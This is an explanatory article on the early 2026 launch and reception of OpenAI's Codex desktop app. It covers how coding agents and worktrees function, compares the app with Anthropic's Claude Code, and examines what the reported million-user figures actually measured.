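# Early adoption and reception of OpenAI's Codex desktop app

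## Codex, Claude Code and the launch of February 2026

The Codex app is a desktop program for directing several AI coding agents at once. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released it for Apple's macOS on 2 February 2026 and for Windows on 4 March. Programmers could already use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from a terminal (a window for typed commands), inside a code editor or over the web. Its main rival was Claude Code, the coding agent of Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees. A week after the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced more than a million downloads. It is harder than that week's headlines suggested to establish whether this meant a million users, or whether the app won anyone over from Claude Code.

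### How a coding agent fixes a bug

A coding agent takes on a whole task. It writes code, runs it, reads the results and continues until the task is done, whereas earlier AI tools for programmers mostly completed the line a person was typing. In *What is agentic engineering?*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison defines an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal, and a coding agent as one that can write and execute code.

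Such an agent has two parts, a model and a harness. The model is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text but cannot open a file or run a program by itself. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, files, permissions and instructions. It also tracks the task's progress and controls what the model reads next. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka includes both of these jobs in his definition in *Components of A Coding Agent*.

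The agent works on a repository, which is a project's files together with a record of every change to them. Most programmers keep that record with a program called Git and store a shared copy of the repository on a site such as GitHub.

Suppose a program that counts the lines in a file fails whenever the file's name contains an apostrophe. (OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) shows a similar repair, to a command that failed on special characters.) The programmer types a sentence describing the problem. The OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the harness puts this request at the end of a longer prompt. The earlier parts contain standing instructions for the model, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, and the location of the project.

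The model replies with either a final message to the user or, more often early in a task, a tool call. A tool call is a structured request for the harness to run something, such as a search for the code that handles file names. The harness runs the search, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The next reply might contain an edit to one line, and the one after that a command to run the project's tests. If a test fails, the harness adds the error text to the prompt and the model tries again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

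What the programmer then looks at is a diff, a line-by-line display of what the agent changed. For this bug it could be two lines long:

```
- subprocess.run("wc -l " + name, shell=True)
+ subprocess.run(["wc", "-l", name])
```

The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign marks the new one. The old code pasted the file's name into a longer command, where an apostrophe looks like the start of a quotation. The new code passes the name as a separate item.

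If the diff looks right, the change goes into the repository's history on a branch, a line of work separate from the main version. The programmer then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to bring the branch into the main version. Colleagues read the diff, automated tests run again, and somebody merges the branch. The program's other users get the fix only after the merge. OpenAI told customers in May 2025 that it was still essential to read and check the agent's code before merging it, so a person who runs six agents has six diffs to read.

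Willison points out in *How coding agents work* that a model has no memory between replies, so the harness has to resend the whole conversation each time, and each round of the loop is longer than the last. This raises the cost because companies charge by the token, the unit of text in which they measure a model's input and output, although they charge less for text their servers have just processed. Even with that discount, Bolin says a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, which helps explain why subscriptions have usage limits and why developers care so much about them.

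### Codex before the app

OpenAI has used the name Codex for several things. The first Codex, in 2021, was a model that powered GitHub Copilot, an early tool for completing lines of code. OpenAI retired the model in 2023, and The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Codex* treats the later product's name as a reference to it.

Codex began as Codex CLI, a coding agent for the terminal that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025 alongside two new models. OpenAI also published the program's source code, and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*, called the program the company's first significant open-source tool since 2019. Willison (2025), in *openai/codex*, compared it with Anthropic's product the same day, writing that it looked like OpenAI's version of Claude Code.

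OpenAI launched a cloud service under the same name a month later, on 16 May. Whereas the terminal program edits files on the user's machine while the user watches, the cloud service copied the repository into an isolated container on OpenAI's servers, worked there for between one and 30 minutes, and returned a finished change with supporting logs and test results. The user could then ask for revisions or turn the result into a pull request. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex*, put the usual wait at eight to ten minutes. Users could run many tasks at once but could not correct an agent in the middle of a task, and OpenAI acknowledged that handing work to a remote agent took longer than editing interactively. The company expected the two ways of working to converge and predicted that programmers would eventually produce most good code by delegating to several agents at once.

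An extension for code editors followed, and Codex left its preview stage in October 2025, according to Financial News (2026). By January 2026 OpenAI was using "Codex" for the whole set of tools. They all ran on the same harness, so the February app mainly added a new way to reach an existing agent. The models also have "Codex" in their names (the app launched with GPT-5.2-Codex), which confuses careful readers. OpenAI reported at the launch that more than a million developers had used Codex in the previous month, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Codex app for macOS to speed up software projects* (2026) describes them as users of the model.

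### Claude Code's position in January 2026

Anthropic had released Claude Code in late February 2025, some seven weeks before Codex CLI, and opened it to the general public in May. Six months later, in November, it reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue, as Anthropic disclosed when it bought Bun, a maker of tools for JavaScript programmers. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic acquires Bun*, explains that run-rate revenue is the current month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so Claude Code was bringing in about $83 million a month. Anthropic's run rate across all its products had been $7 billion in October.

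That disclosure came on 2 December, exactly two months before the Codex app launched. SiliconANGLE cited a report that the figure grew by at least $100 million during December. OpenAI's launch announcement gave usage numbers for Codex but no revenue, so it offers no directly comparable figure.

Attention shifted to Claude Code over the same weeks. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) dates its surge in popularity to the winter, when professionals and amateurs had spare time to try it. Every's *OpenAI Has Some Catching Up to Do* (2026), an essay of 16 January, describes an informal poll at a dinner for about 20 startup founders. Almost every programmer there named Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, as the tool they used daily. The essay's author reckons that a month earlier the answers would have been split between several products, including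 Codex. One dinner is thin evidence, and the author calls the group a narrow slice of the market. The author had also hit the usage limit on Codex that morning and still rated it highly for complex, detailed work.

A survey of 100 large companies by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which VentureBeat summarised on launch day, gives a less lopsided picture. OpenAI's models were in production use at 78% of the companies and Anthropic's at 44%. Anthropic had gained the most ground since May 2025 and led in software development, but most of the companies relied on GitHub Copilot for coding rather than Codex or Claude Code. OpenAI was behind among startup programmers and probably in revenue from coding agents, but it remained the larger supplier overall. By OpenAI's count, use of Codex had doubled since mid-December.

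Anthropic meanwhile sought users who do not program. On 12 January it released Cowork, which applies the technology behind Claude Code to ordinary office files. The user gives it access to a folder, and it can sort downloads, turn screenshots of receipts into a spreadsheet or draft a report from notes. At first it was available only to subscribers to the Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*). Anthropic extended it to the cheaper Pro plan on 16 January and to business customers a week later (Anthropic, 2026, *Cowork*).

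### Launch day

OpenAI (2026) presented the app as "a command center for agents". It argued that models could now carry a long task from start to finish, and that the difficulty had shifted to the user, who had to direct and check several agents. It considered code editors and terminals the wrong place to do that. The app gives each agent its own thread and its own copy of the code.

Alexander Embiricos, who led the product, told reporters at a press briefing that programmers had once used AI for small chunks of code but began handing over entire features after the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December. Altman added that he had just finished a fairly big project without opening a code editor. The day's coverage left it unclear how long an agent could work alone. OpenAI wrote of projects spanning "hours, days, or weeks", whereas VentureBeat, after the same briefing, gave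 a limit of 30 minutes.

Press coverage presented the app as a response to Anthropic. SiliconANGLE began with Claude Code's $1 billion milestone, which it suggested may have led OpenAI to put more resources into Codex. VentureBeat wrote that the timing appeared designed to defend OpenAI's position in coding tools. The headline of Republic World's *OpenAI Launches Codex App for Mac* (2026) included the phrase "to Catch Up With AI Coding Rivals". Nolan's Fortune article, *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models* (2026), instead compared the app with Cowork and described both as products for people who are not software developers.

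That last comparison is loose, because the app is built around repositories, branches and diffs, which mean little to someone who wants a folder of receipts sorted. OpenAI did hope for a wider public, and it advertised uses such as spreadsheets and documents. Willison (2026) drew a more modest parallel on launch day, writing that Anthropic had needed a second name to sell its agent for general office work, whereas OpenAI could probably keep "Codex" for both coding and office work.

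Nobody at OpenAI confirmed the press's reading of the company's motive, so it remains an inference. OpenAI had announced its bet on many agents working in parallel in May 2025, when Claude Code was only just reaching the public. The idea is therefore very unlikely to have been a reaction to Claude Code's revenue, though the timing and budget might have been. When reporters asked how Codex differed from Claude Code, Thibault Sottiaux, the head of the Codex team, first cited models that work reliably for long periods, then an app built to make use of that. Altman called GPT-5.2 "the strongest model by far" for complex systems. Both men based the case for the new app largely on its model, which was about to change.

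### The ten days that followed

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February | OpenAI releases the Codex app for macOS |
| 5 February | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex; Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 8 February | OpenAI advertises Codex during the Super Bowl |
| 9 February | Altman reports more than a million downloads in the first week |
| 12 February | OpenAI releases the fast model Codex-Spark |

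Some outlets date the launch to 3 February, but there was only one release. *OpenAI unveils Codex macOS app for multi-agent coding* (Mitchell, 2026), for example, comes from New Zealand, where it was already the morning of the 3rd when Fortune's story appeared in New York.

OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on 5 February, in what Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) called a duel. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) announced that the new model was immediately available in the app to paying subscribers, who could now redirect an agent while it worked, which the cloud service of May 2025 had not allowed. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* introduced "agent teams" to Claude Code, in which several agents work on a job together. This gave Claude Code a counterpart to the app's central selling point within three days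 of the app's launch.

Anthropic then bought Super Bowl spots mocking advertisements inside chatbots, plainly referring to OpenAI's plans for ChatGPT. Altman called them "clearly dishonest". OpenAI's own 60-second spot showed people making things, mentioned Codex and ended on the line "You Can Just Build Things". Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*, saw the contest shifting from model performance to brand and trust.

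eWeek's *1M Downloads Later, OpenAI Hints Codex's Free Ride Won't Last* quotes Altman's post from the next day, which gave the number of people who had downloaded the app but not how many kept using it. The new main model, the advertisement and a temporary offer of free access all fell within the week he was counting. Codex-Spark came out three days after the post, too late to affect the count. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes it as a smaller version of the new model that produces more than 1,000 tokens per second on special chips and is available only to subscribers to the expensive Pro plan.

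## How the app runs several agents, and what reviewers said

The Codex app looks like a chat program. SiliconANGLE compared its plain message box to ChatGPT's. A sidebar lists the user's projects, which are folders of code, and the threads within each project. A thread is a conversation with one agent about one task, and the user can start another thread while the first is still running.

At the start of a thread, the user chooses where the agent will work. In "Local" mode, it edits the same files the user is working on. In "Cloud" mode, it works on OpenAI's servers, as the 2025 service did. In "Worktree" mode, it gets a separate copy of the project on the user's computer, so several agents can work on one project at once. OpenAI's documentation, *Codex*, describes these modes, but this version was written after the Windows release of 4 March, so some of the controls may be newer than the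 February app.

### Two agents in one repository

A repository normally has one working copy, meaning the project's files as they currently are on disk. If two agents edited that copy at once, one agent's half-finished edit could make the other's tests fail, and the diff would mix the work of both. To avoid this, Git lets programmers create a worktree, a second working copy that has its own files but shares the project's history. Programmers could already make worktrees by typing commands, but the app makes them automatically.

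Take the line-counting program that failed on apostrophes, and suppose its author now wants two things: the repair, and a new option to count words instead of lines. The author opens two threads, selects "Worktree" in both, picks the main branch as the starting point and types one task into each. The app then does roughly what these commands would do (the folder names are invented):

```
git worktree add --detach fix-apostrophe main
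git worktree add --detach count-words main
```

The word `detach` means that neither copy belongs to a branch yet, so the app can make many copies without cluttering the project's list of branches. A new worktree contains only the files Git tracks, which often don't include the add-on libraries a program needs. The user can write a setup script that installs them in each new worktree. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide covers the problem of code that won't run in a worktree.

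Each agent now runs its own loop in its own folder. The first agent returns the same repair as before, replacing the faulty line with `subprocess.run(["wc", "-l", name])`.

The second agent started from the same faulty line and never saw the correction. It adds the new feature like this, where `option` holds the code for either lines or words:

```
- subprocess.run("wc -l " + name, shell=True)
+ subprocess.run("wc " + option + " " + name, shell=True)
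```

The author reads each diff in the app's review pane. To comment on a line, the author clicks the plus sign beside it, then sends a message telling the agent to address the comments. The author can also accept or undo the changes one block at a time. The pane shows every uncommitted change in that working copy, including any the author made by hand. It works only for projects that use Git. If both diffs look acceptable, the author clicks "Create branch here" in each thread, commits the changes and opens two pull requests without leaving the app.

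The first pull request merges cleanly. On the second, Git compares both branches with the version they started from, finds that each has changed the same line, and stops. Neither line will do. The first cannot count words, and the second brings back the apostrophe bug. The right answer combines them:

```
subprocess.run(["wc", option, name])
```

OpenAI wrote in its launch post that worktrees let several agents work on one repository "without conflicts", but this is true only while the agents are working. Conflicts appear later, when the changes are merged, and whoever resolves them has to know what both changes were for. Delaying the conflicts is still useful because each diff can be read by itself and no agent can break another's tests.

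Conflicts that Git reports are also easier to deal with than those it misses. The second agent could instead have put the word count in a new function elsewhere in the file and copied the old way of building the command. Git would then have merged both branches without reporting a conflict, leaving the apostrophe bug in the new function until a test or a careful reader caught it.

An agent can do some of the merging, but somebody still has to check the result. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, listed merge conflicts among the chores that Codex handles well, in a post reproduced in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's early March 2026 round-up, *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5*. Another approach is to divide the work so that the agents never edit the same lines. A commenter on Hacker News, a programmers' discussion site, doubted the hype about parallel agents but expected them to save time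 where two parts of a program meet at an agreed boundary, such as between a server and the screens that use it.

Worktrees also cause smaller problems. Git allows a branch to be open in only one working copy at a time, so the author cannot switch to the new branch in the usual folder to try it out. The app's "Hand off" button moves the thread and its code to that folder, but leaves behind any files on the project's ignore list. Worktrees also take up disk space, because each has its own files and libraries. By default, the app keeps the 15 most recent worktrees and saves a snapshot of each older one before deleting it.

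Users of Claude Code could already do most of this in February with more effort, so the Codex app's advantage was mostly convenience. One Hacker News commenter had run parallel agents in Claude Code for almost nine months. Others used separate programs such as Conductor, which creates a worktree for Claude Code with one click, and some pointed out that Anthropic's own desktop app already ran Claude Code in worktrees. Kieran Klaassen, a tester quoted in *OpenAI's New Codex App Is Gold for Senior Engineers* (Shipper and Parrott, 2026), thought the Codex app's parallel threads were especially useful for people who did not want to understand worktrees. By early March, the terminal version of Claude Code also supported worktrees. Anthropic's *Changelog* mentions a `claude --worktree` command, with a setting that copies only the necessary folders of a very large repository.

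In the Codex app, the user divides up the work, and the agent in one thread has no information about the others. In Claude Code's agent teams, a lead agent divides the work, the members share a task list and can challenge each other's findings, and the user can talk to any member directly. Anthropic recommended teams for jobs in which each member can own a separate piece, so a team needs the same careful division of work as a set of threads. The feature was experimental and expensive, and users had to switch it on in a settings file. Mowshowitz passed on enthusiastic reports, including one user's estimate that a team finished 2.5 times faster and did the job better.

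### The person reading the diffs

In the example, one person had to read two diffs, notice that the second brought back the bug, and combine them. A third agent would not have reduced this work and would have added another diff to review. More agents therefore help only until the reviewer is always busy, after which finished work waits in a queue. Shipper and Parrott, who otherwise liked the app, wrote of diff reviews that "feel like homework".

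Parallel work still became common. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* gives OpenAI's figure that over 60% of Codex users in June had two or more tasks running together at least once in the day, up from fewer than half in mid-April. Even two tasks in unrelated projects that overlapped for a minute would count, and the figure doesn't show how many people ran agents side by side in one repository or how carefully they read the results.

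Some heavy users found supervising agents tiring. Quentin Rousseau, the technology chief of the software company Rootly, told Axios in March that ordinary hard work was like running a marathon, whereas managing agents was like a gripping television series that "keeps you up all night". Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, described colleagues who ran many agents and then slept badly and napped during the day. These anecdotes are about enthusiasts and concern Claude Code as much as Codex, but they are consistent with the demands of one person reviewing the work of many agents.

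### Steering and queueing

Steering, introduced alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, lets users correct an agent in the middle of its task instead of queueing a message until the task is over. The agent's loop makes this fairly easy to support, since the harness sends the conversation back to the model at every round and can include a new message in the next one. Users can choose between steering and queueing under "Follow-up behavior" in the app's settings, and an update a few days later made queueing the default.

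Both are useful. If the agent repairing the apostrophe bug starts to rewrite the whole file, the instruction "change only the call to `wc`" helps far more if it arrives immediately than after the rewrite. A request to add a test for file names with apostrophes can wait, and might distract the agent if it arrived during the repair.

Users noticed the feature quickly. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Mowshowitz quoted two who called it underrated. Siqi Chen, writing about the terminal program, liked being able to redirect the agent without the risk of interrupting its session. The other, who posts as Vox, saw a "huge" difference between catching a wrong turn immediately and waiting for it to end. Nick Dobos praised the app for offering both methods. He sometimes queued five to ten messages and then picked one to send immediately.

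Mowshowitz thought Claude Code ought to be able to do the same, but he understood that a message sent during a task effectively interrupted it. He therefore considered steering a real advantage for Codex on long tasks until Anthropic fixed the problem. He was relying on other people's reports for serious programming. His admittedly incomplete list of Claude Code's upgrades in early March does not mention a fix, but it does include Remote Control, which lets a user direct Claude Code from a phone.

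Steering helps only users who are watching the agent, though, and someone with six threads open can closely watch only one at a time. The app can notify users when a task finishes or needs permission to continue, but not when an agent has misunderstood the job.

### Skills and automations

A skill is a folder of instructions, resources and scripts that teaches an agent a particular job, so that the user does not have to explain the job every time. OpenAI's documentation includes a complete example called `recent-code-bugfix`. It begins with a name and a description of when to use it, which is to find and fix a bug that the current programmer introduced within the last week. The instructions then take the agent through the job:

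1. List the programmer's recent changes.
2. Find a failure that those changes caused, and stop if the only failures are unrelated.
3. Make the smallest repair that fits the project's conventions.
4. Run the narrowest test that would confirm it.
5. Report the cause, the repair and the test.

Users can call a skill by typing a dollar sign and its name, or let Codex choose one based on its description. Skills made in the app also work in the terminal program and the editor extension, and a team can share them by storing them in its repository. OpenAI had built hundreds of skills for its own staff. It supplied the app with a library of them, including ones that turn designs from the drawing program Figma into working screens, put a website online, or edit spreadsheets and PDFs.

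Willison (2026), in *Introducing the Codex app*, considered skills and automations the app's most notable additions to the terminal program's features. He had tried the app for a few days before its release, and his screenshot shows him asking it to write a skill for shot-scraper, his tool for taking pictures of web pages. The agent used a skill for creating skills, read the project's code and documentation, and produced instructions, a short command reference and a packaged copy to share.

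Claude Code already had skills, and one Hacker News commenter cited them as a case of OpenAI adopting a standard that Anthropic had pushed first. The app added a screen for browsing and managing them. Skills do not necessarily transfer well from one agent to the other. Danielle Fong, whom Mowshowitz quoted, found GPT-5.3-Codex impressive on big tasks but less adept with a large collection of skills built in Claude Code. Another user, already struggling to maintain skills and custom tools for one agent, said doing so for two sounded "exhausting". People who had put a lot of work into their Claude Code setup therefore had a reason to stay that had little to do with which app was better.

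An automation is a task that the app starts by itself on a schedule. In one example from OpenAI's documentation, the app tells an agent once a day to check the last 24 hours of the programmer's changes and run the bug-fixing skill, `recent-code-bugfix`, on them. In a Git project, each run gets a new worktree. If the agent finds something, the app puts the result in an inbox for the user to review. Otherwise, it archives the run. OpenAI's teams used automations to sort incoming bug reports, summarise failed tests and write daily release briefs.

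At launch, Willison noted, automations could run only while the laptop was on. He opened the app's database on his own machine and found tables for the automations, their past runs and the inbox, including the time of each automation's next run. With the schedule stored there, the computer had to be awake when a task was due. According to OpenAI's documentation, the app must also be running. In February, OpenAI promised to let automations start from the cloud.

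Another weakness of automations is that nobody is there to answer questions. Under the default restrictions, a step that needs the network fails. OpenAI advises users to try the instructions by hand first and to read the first few results closely. Frequent schedules also leave many worktrees on the disk and produce more results for the same person to read.

Claude Code's desktop version had no scheduler at first, and Mowshowitz had been scheduling his tasks with a script on his computer. Within about a month, by early March, Anthropic had closed most of this gap. It added scheduled tasks, which he found "a lot cleaner and easier", and a `/loop` command that repeats an instruction at a chosen interval for up to three days.

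### A racing game from one prompt

OpenAI's main demonstration at the launch was a browser racing game called Voxel Velocity. It has eight tracks, eight characters, eight kinds of items to use against opponents, and seven computer-controlled rivals. Codex built it with two skills, one for developing web games and one for generating images. OpenAI wrote that Codex worked independently, used more than 7 million tokens and needed "just one initial user prompt". Codex also tested the game by playing it.

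The "initial" prompt was a detailed specification that set even the length of each speed boost to a tenth of a second. Later in the same post, OpenAI explained that Codex was "then continuously reprompted" from a random list of ten generic prompts. In the one prompt it printed, OpenAI told the agent to play the game, identify what was missing compared with the original, add a few of the missing features and test each one. It is impressive that no person had to read the game's code and decide what came next. But the agent was prompted repeatedly over the 7 million tokens it used, and a user who wanted the same result would have to keep prompting it too.

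OpenAI also published earlier versions of the game so that readers could see how it improved. Hacker News commenters who played them were less sure that it had improved. One noticed that the opening screen told players to press Enter to start, although Enter changed the selection, and was surprised that the agent's testing had missed this. Another thought that building the game by hand would have taken most of a week, but saw plenty of small flaws. A third compared the versions made with 60,000, 800,000 and 7 million tokens, and wrote that the later ones looked more finished but played almost exactly the same.

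If that is right, the last 6 million tokens produced mostly polish. One person suggested in a reply that the agent had used them to reread and regenerate large parts of the project for each minor fix. That is plausible, given how much text the harness resends at every round. The demonstration is decent evidence that an agent could keep working on a well-specified job for a long time. But OpenAI presented it as the work of a single agent taking several roles in turn, so it provides very little evidence about managing several agents at once, which was the app's purpose.

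Altman wrote that building an app with Codex was "very fun" until he asked it for ideas for new features and found that a couple were better than his own. "I felt a little useless, and it was sad," he wrote. *I felt a little useless, and it was sad* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covered the post for Fortune two days after the launch. The quality of the suggestions unsettled him, and those come from the model, so his post was not really a comment on the desktop app. Aditya Agarwal, a former technology chief of Dropbox, described a similar sadness after a weekend of programming with Claude. Altman has an obvious interest in people believing that Codex has better ideas than he does, and Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, warned Lichtenberg against assuming such confessions are entirely sincere, because they also advertise the product.

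### Reviews of the app

The fullest early review was *Vibe Check* (2026) by Every, a company that publishes a technology newsletter and makes software. It concluded that OpenAI had "nailed the interface" but that the app was "built for hardcore engineering". Four of the company's staff tried the app before its release, and three were enthusiastic.

Dan Shipper, the chief executive, had been doing 80% of his agent work in Claude Code and 20% in Codex, but the new app made the split even. He still went back to Claude Code for speed and for work on how a product feels to use. He called the Codex app the first to draw him away from the terminal since Claude Code came out. Naveen Naidu, who manages the dictation program Monologue, checked his records in it and saw that he was dictating far less in the terminal than before. Andrey Galko, the engineering lead, liked being able to move a task between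 the laptop and the cloud, though the review also found limitations in that feature.

Klaassen was the exception. He thought the interface was nice but saw the return to windows and buttons as a step backward. He expected agents to need less human control over time, and he already trusted Claude Code to work through a task on its own. He considered the app a solid option for developers who "aren't there yet".

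This disagreement is about how closely people should supervise agents. The app is designed for people who want to inspect the work, with a review pane, line comments and a "Hand off" button. If Klaassen is right, these features will matter less with every new model. Anthropic's usage data, which Mowshowitz summarised in March, partly supports Klaassen's view. Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupted it more often. They no longer approved each step, but they still paid attention, and the apostrophe example suggests why they might still want to read the final diff.

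Willison called the desktop version "a solid app" that put a nice interface on the terminal program's abilities. The reviewers, four colleagues and one blogger, were a small group who all had early access and already worked with coding agents. Their praise is good evidence that the app suited experienced users, but it doesn't show how beginners fared.

The Hacker News discussion was more hostile, and much of it repeated old arguments about Electron, the software on which OpenAI built the app, rather than assessing the app itself. Electron lets a company write a desktop program as a web page and ship it with a copy of the Chrome browser inside, so the same code runs on different operating systems. Critics said such programs are large and use too much memory. They also found it odd that a company selling an AI programmer had not used it to write a native Mac program. Defenders replied that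 a single version is much quicker to change than three, and that the popular code editor VS Code also runs on Electron.

People who had tried the app made more specific complaints. One user, who had been impressed by Codex for two months and was eager to try the app, got stuck on the "Loading projects..." screen and then found that links to the documentation were broken. An OpenAI employee replied that the links should now work and that loading "should definitely be snappier". Another user wrote that the undo button didn't clearly show whether it had undone anything.

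That last complaint came from the angriest review in the discussion. A user called jtrn had asked the app to update an old room-booking program, and it made a mess of the job. Claude Code then completed the same task quickly on the first attempt, and jtrn concluded that OpenAI was doomed. jtrn later withdrew the prediction after finding the app "VERY good" with GPT-5.3-Codex, and attributed the first result partly to bad luck. The model had changed much more than the app had, which is a reason to be careful with any verdict from the first three days.

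The other common complaint was that the app ran only on Macs. One commenter called this "complacent at best, contemptuous at worst", while another thought macOS was the obvious place to start with a tool for developers. Romain Huet, who works on Codex at OpenAI, replied that the company had chosen Electron so that it could support Windows and Linux. Embiricos added that Windows was taking longer because it has fewer built-in ways to restrict what an agent can reach. The Windows version followed a month later. OpenAI's later documentation, *Codex app*, offers a version for older Macs with Intel processors, but Linux users could still only sign up for news.

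In the week in February when Altman counted a million downloads, the app ran only on Macs with Apple's own chips, so older Intel Macs were excluded too. At least one person in the Hacker News discussion had installed it on an Intel Mac, where it would not start.

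## What the reported million users counted

When OpenAI announced the app on 2 February, it wrote that more than a million developers had used Codex in the past month. Four days later, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Claude Code #4* that the app "already has a million active users". Altman posted about a million downloads on 9 February, and on 18 February Every reported that more than a million people used Codex each week. These four figures are easy to confuse, but they measure different things.

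| Date (2026) | What the figure counted | Product | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Developers who had used it | Codex in any form | The past month |
| 6 February | "Active users" | The app | None given |
| 9 February | People who had downloaded it | The app | Its first week |
| 18 February | Users | Codex in any form | A week |

A programmer who tried Codex in a terminal on 10 January and did not use it again counts only towards OpenAI's monthly figure. Someone who uses Codex in a code editor every day counts towards both the monthly and weekly figures, even if they have never opened the app. Anyone who uses Codex in a given week also counts towards that month, so a monthly total is at least as large as any weekly total within it. The million developers OpenAI reported for January could therefore mean far fewer in a typical week.

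Downloads are the loosest measure of adoption. Amplifying (2026), a site that tracks coding agents, recorded 130.5 million downloads of Codex's terminal program in its busiest week, compared with about 16 million in an ordinary week. These figures don't count people, because much of the traffic to public software libraries comes from automated systems that download a fresh copy of a program whenever they set up a new environment. Amplifying leaves the spike out of its estimate of demand. The desktop app is less exposed to this problem because people generally download it by hand. Altman also wrote of "people" rather than downloads, though he did not explain how OpenAI told one person from another. Even a download by hand doesn't show that someone went on to use the app.

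### The source of "a million active users"

Mowshowitz gave no source for his sentence, which was an aside at the top of a long post about Claude Code. It matches none of the figures OpenAI and Altman gave that week, and the download counts make it very hard to believe. Altman announced more than 200,000 downloads on the first day, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Codex Gains Early Traction as OpenAI Pushes Agent-Led Coding*. The AI Track's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.3-Codex and Frontier Orchestration Platform* put the total above 500,000 within days of the release. The AI Track is a minor outlet, but its number is about what one would expect given Altman's first-day figure and the million he announced a week after the launch.

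So by 6 February the app had probably passed half a million downloads but perhaps not reached a million. Its active users could hardly have outnumbered the people who had installed it.

Mowshowitz most likely misremembered the launch announcement, in which OpenAI presented the app and, near the end, mentioned that more than a million developers had used Codex in the past month. His sentence matches that statement except that it omits the month and refers to the app instead of Codex. This is a guess, but he could have seen an early download count only if someone had published a figure of a million before Altman did. In his next post on Codex, *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, he wrote that the app "quickly picked up a million downloads", which agrees with Altman.

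Other outlets were similarly imprecise. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East changed OpenAI's "past month" to "recent months". eWeek quoted Altman's post exactly but described the downloads as a "rapid surge in users". TechRadar more accurately reported the million downloads and the growth in Codex users as separate facts.

### Working back from June

OpenAI did not say at launch how many people used Codex each week, but it later published figures that allow a rough estimate. On 2 June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put weekly users above 5 million, or "more than 6x" the level at the app's release. Dividing 5 million by six gives about 0.83 million weekly users at launch.

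Both numbers are rounded, so the result is approximate. If "more than 5 million" meant 5.4 million, the launch level could have been as high as 0.9 million. It was almost certainly below a million, since OpenAI did not celebrate 6 million users until July. It was probably also above 0.7 million, because a company advertising its growth would have written "more than 7x" if it could. *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, by 董 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reported that Sottiaux, the head of the Codex team, later put the weekly total in February at under a million.

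Altman posted on 9 February that "overall" Codex users had grown by more than 60% in the app's first week. He did not say whether he meant weekly users, but if he did, the total rose from 0.83 million to about 1.33 million. According to a CNBC report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*, he had told employees in an internal message that growth was about 50%, which would give 1.25 million. Either growth rate would mean that Codex as a whole passed a million weekly users at about the time the app passed a million downloads, which made the two figures easier to confuse.

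This arithmetic also gives some idea of who downloaded the app. Codex gained about half a million weekly users in a week when more than a million people downloaded the app. Downloads therefore outnumbered the net gain in users by about two to one. The gap must consist largely of people who already used Codex and people who downloaded the app without taking it up. Dan Shipper of Every, who was already doing a fifth of his agent work in Codex, is an example of the former: when he adopted the app, he added one to the downloads and nothing to the users. (The estimate is rough, because some existing users will have stopped using Codex that week and newcomers will have replaced them.)

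OpenAI published downloads for the app and active users for Codex, but in its announcements from February to August it never gave the number of active users for the app alone, which is the statistic Mowshowitz's phrase describes. The downloads imply that the app had at most a little over a million active users at the end of its first week, but there is no comparable minimum.

### When Codex tripled

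On 16 February Altman posted that weekly Codex users had more than tripled since the start of 2026, as LatestLY reported. OpenAI gave the same growth figure to the American magazine Fast Company for an article of 27 February. Fast Company Middle East's version, *Inside OpenAI’s fast-growing Codex*, adds that token usage had grown fivefold and that more than a million "developers and other users" relied on Codex at least once a week across the cloud, the app and the command line. It reports the app's million downloads separately.

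A week later, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026) also reported that users had tripled and token use had grown fivefold, but dated both increases differently. Kahn wrote that weekly users, by then 1.6 million, had more than tripled "with the release of the new model", meaning GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out on 5 February. By this account the tripling took a month, whereas Altman and Fast Company dated the growth from New Year.

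Fast Company's dating fits the other figures:

```
New Year:      1.6 million / 3      = 0.53 million
2 February:    5.0 million / 6      = 0.83 million
9 February:    0.83 million x 1.6   = 1.33 million
early March:   1.6 million, as published
```

Kahn's account does not fit the other reported figures. If Codex had about 0.53 million weekly users when the new model arrived, three days after the app, then the 5 million of June would be more than nine times the launch level, and OpenAI is unlikely to have described that as "more than 6x". Growth of 60% from 0.53 million would also have brought Codex to only 0.85 million on 9 February, and the total would then have had to almost double in under a month.

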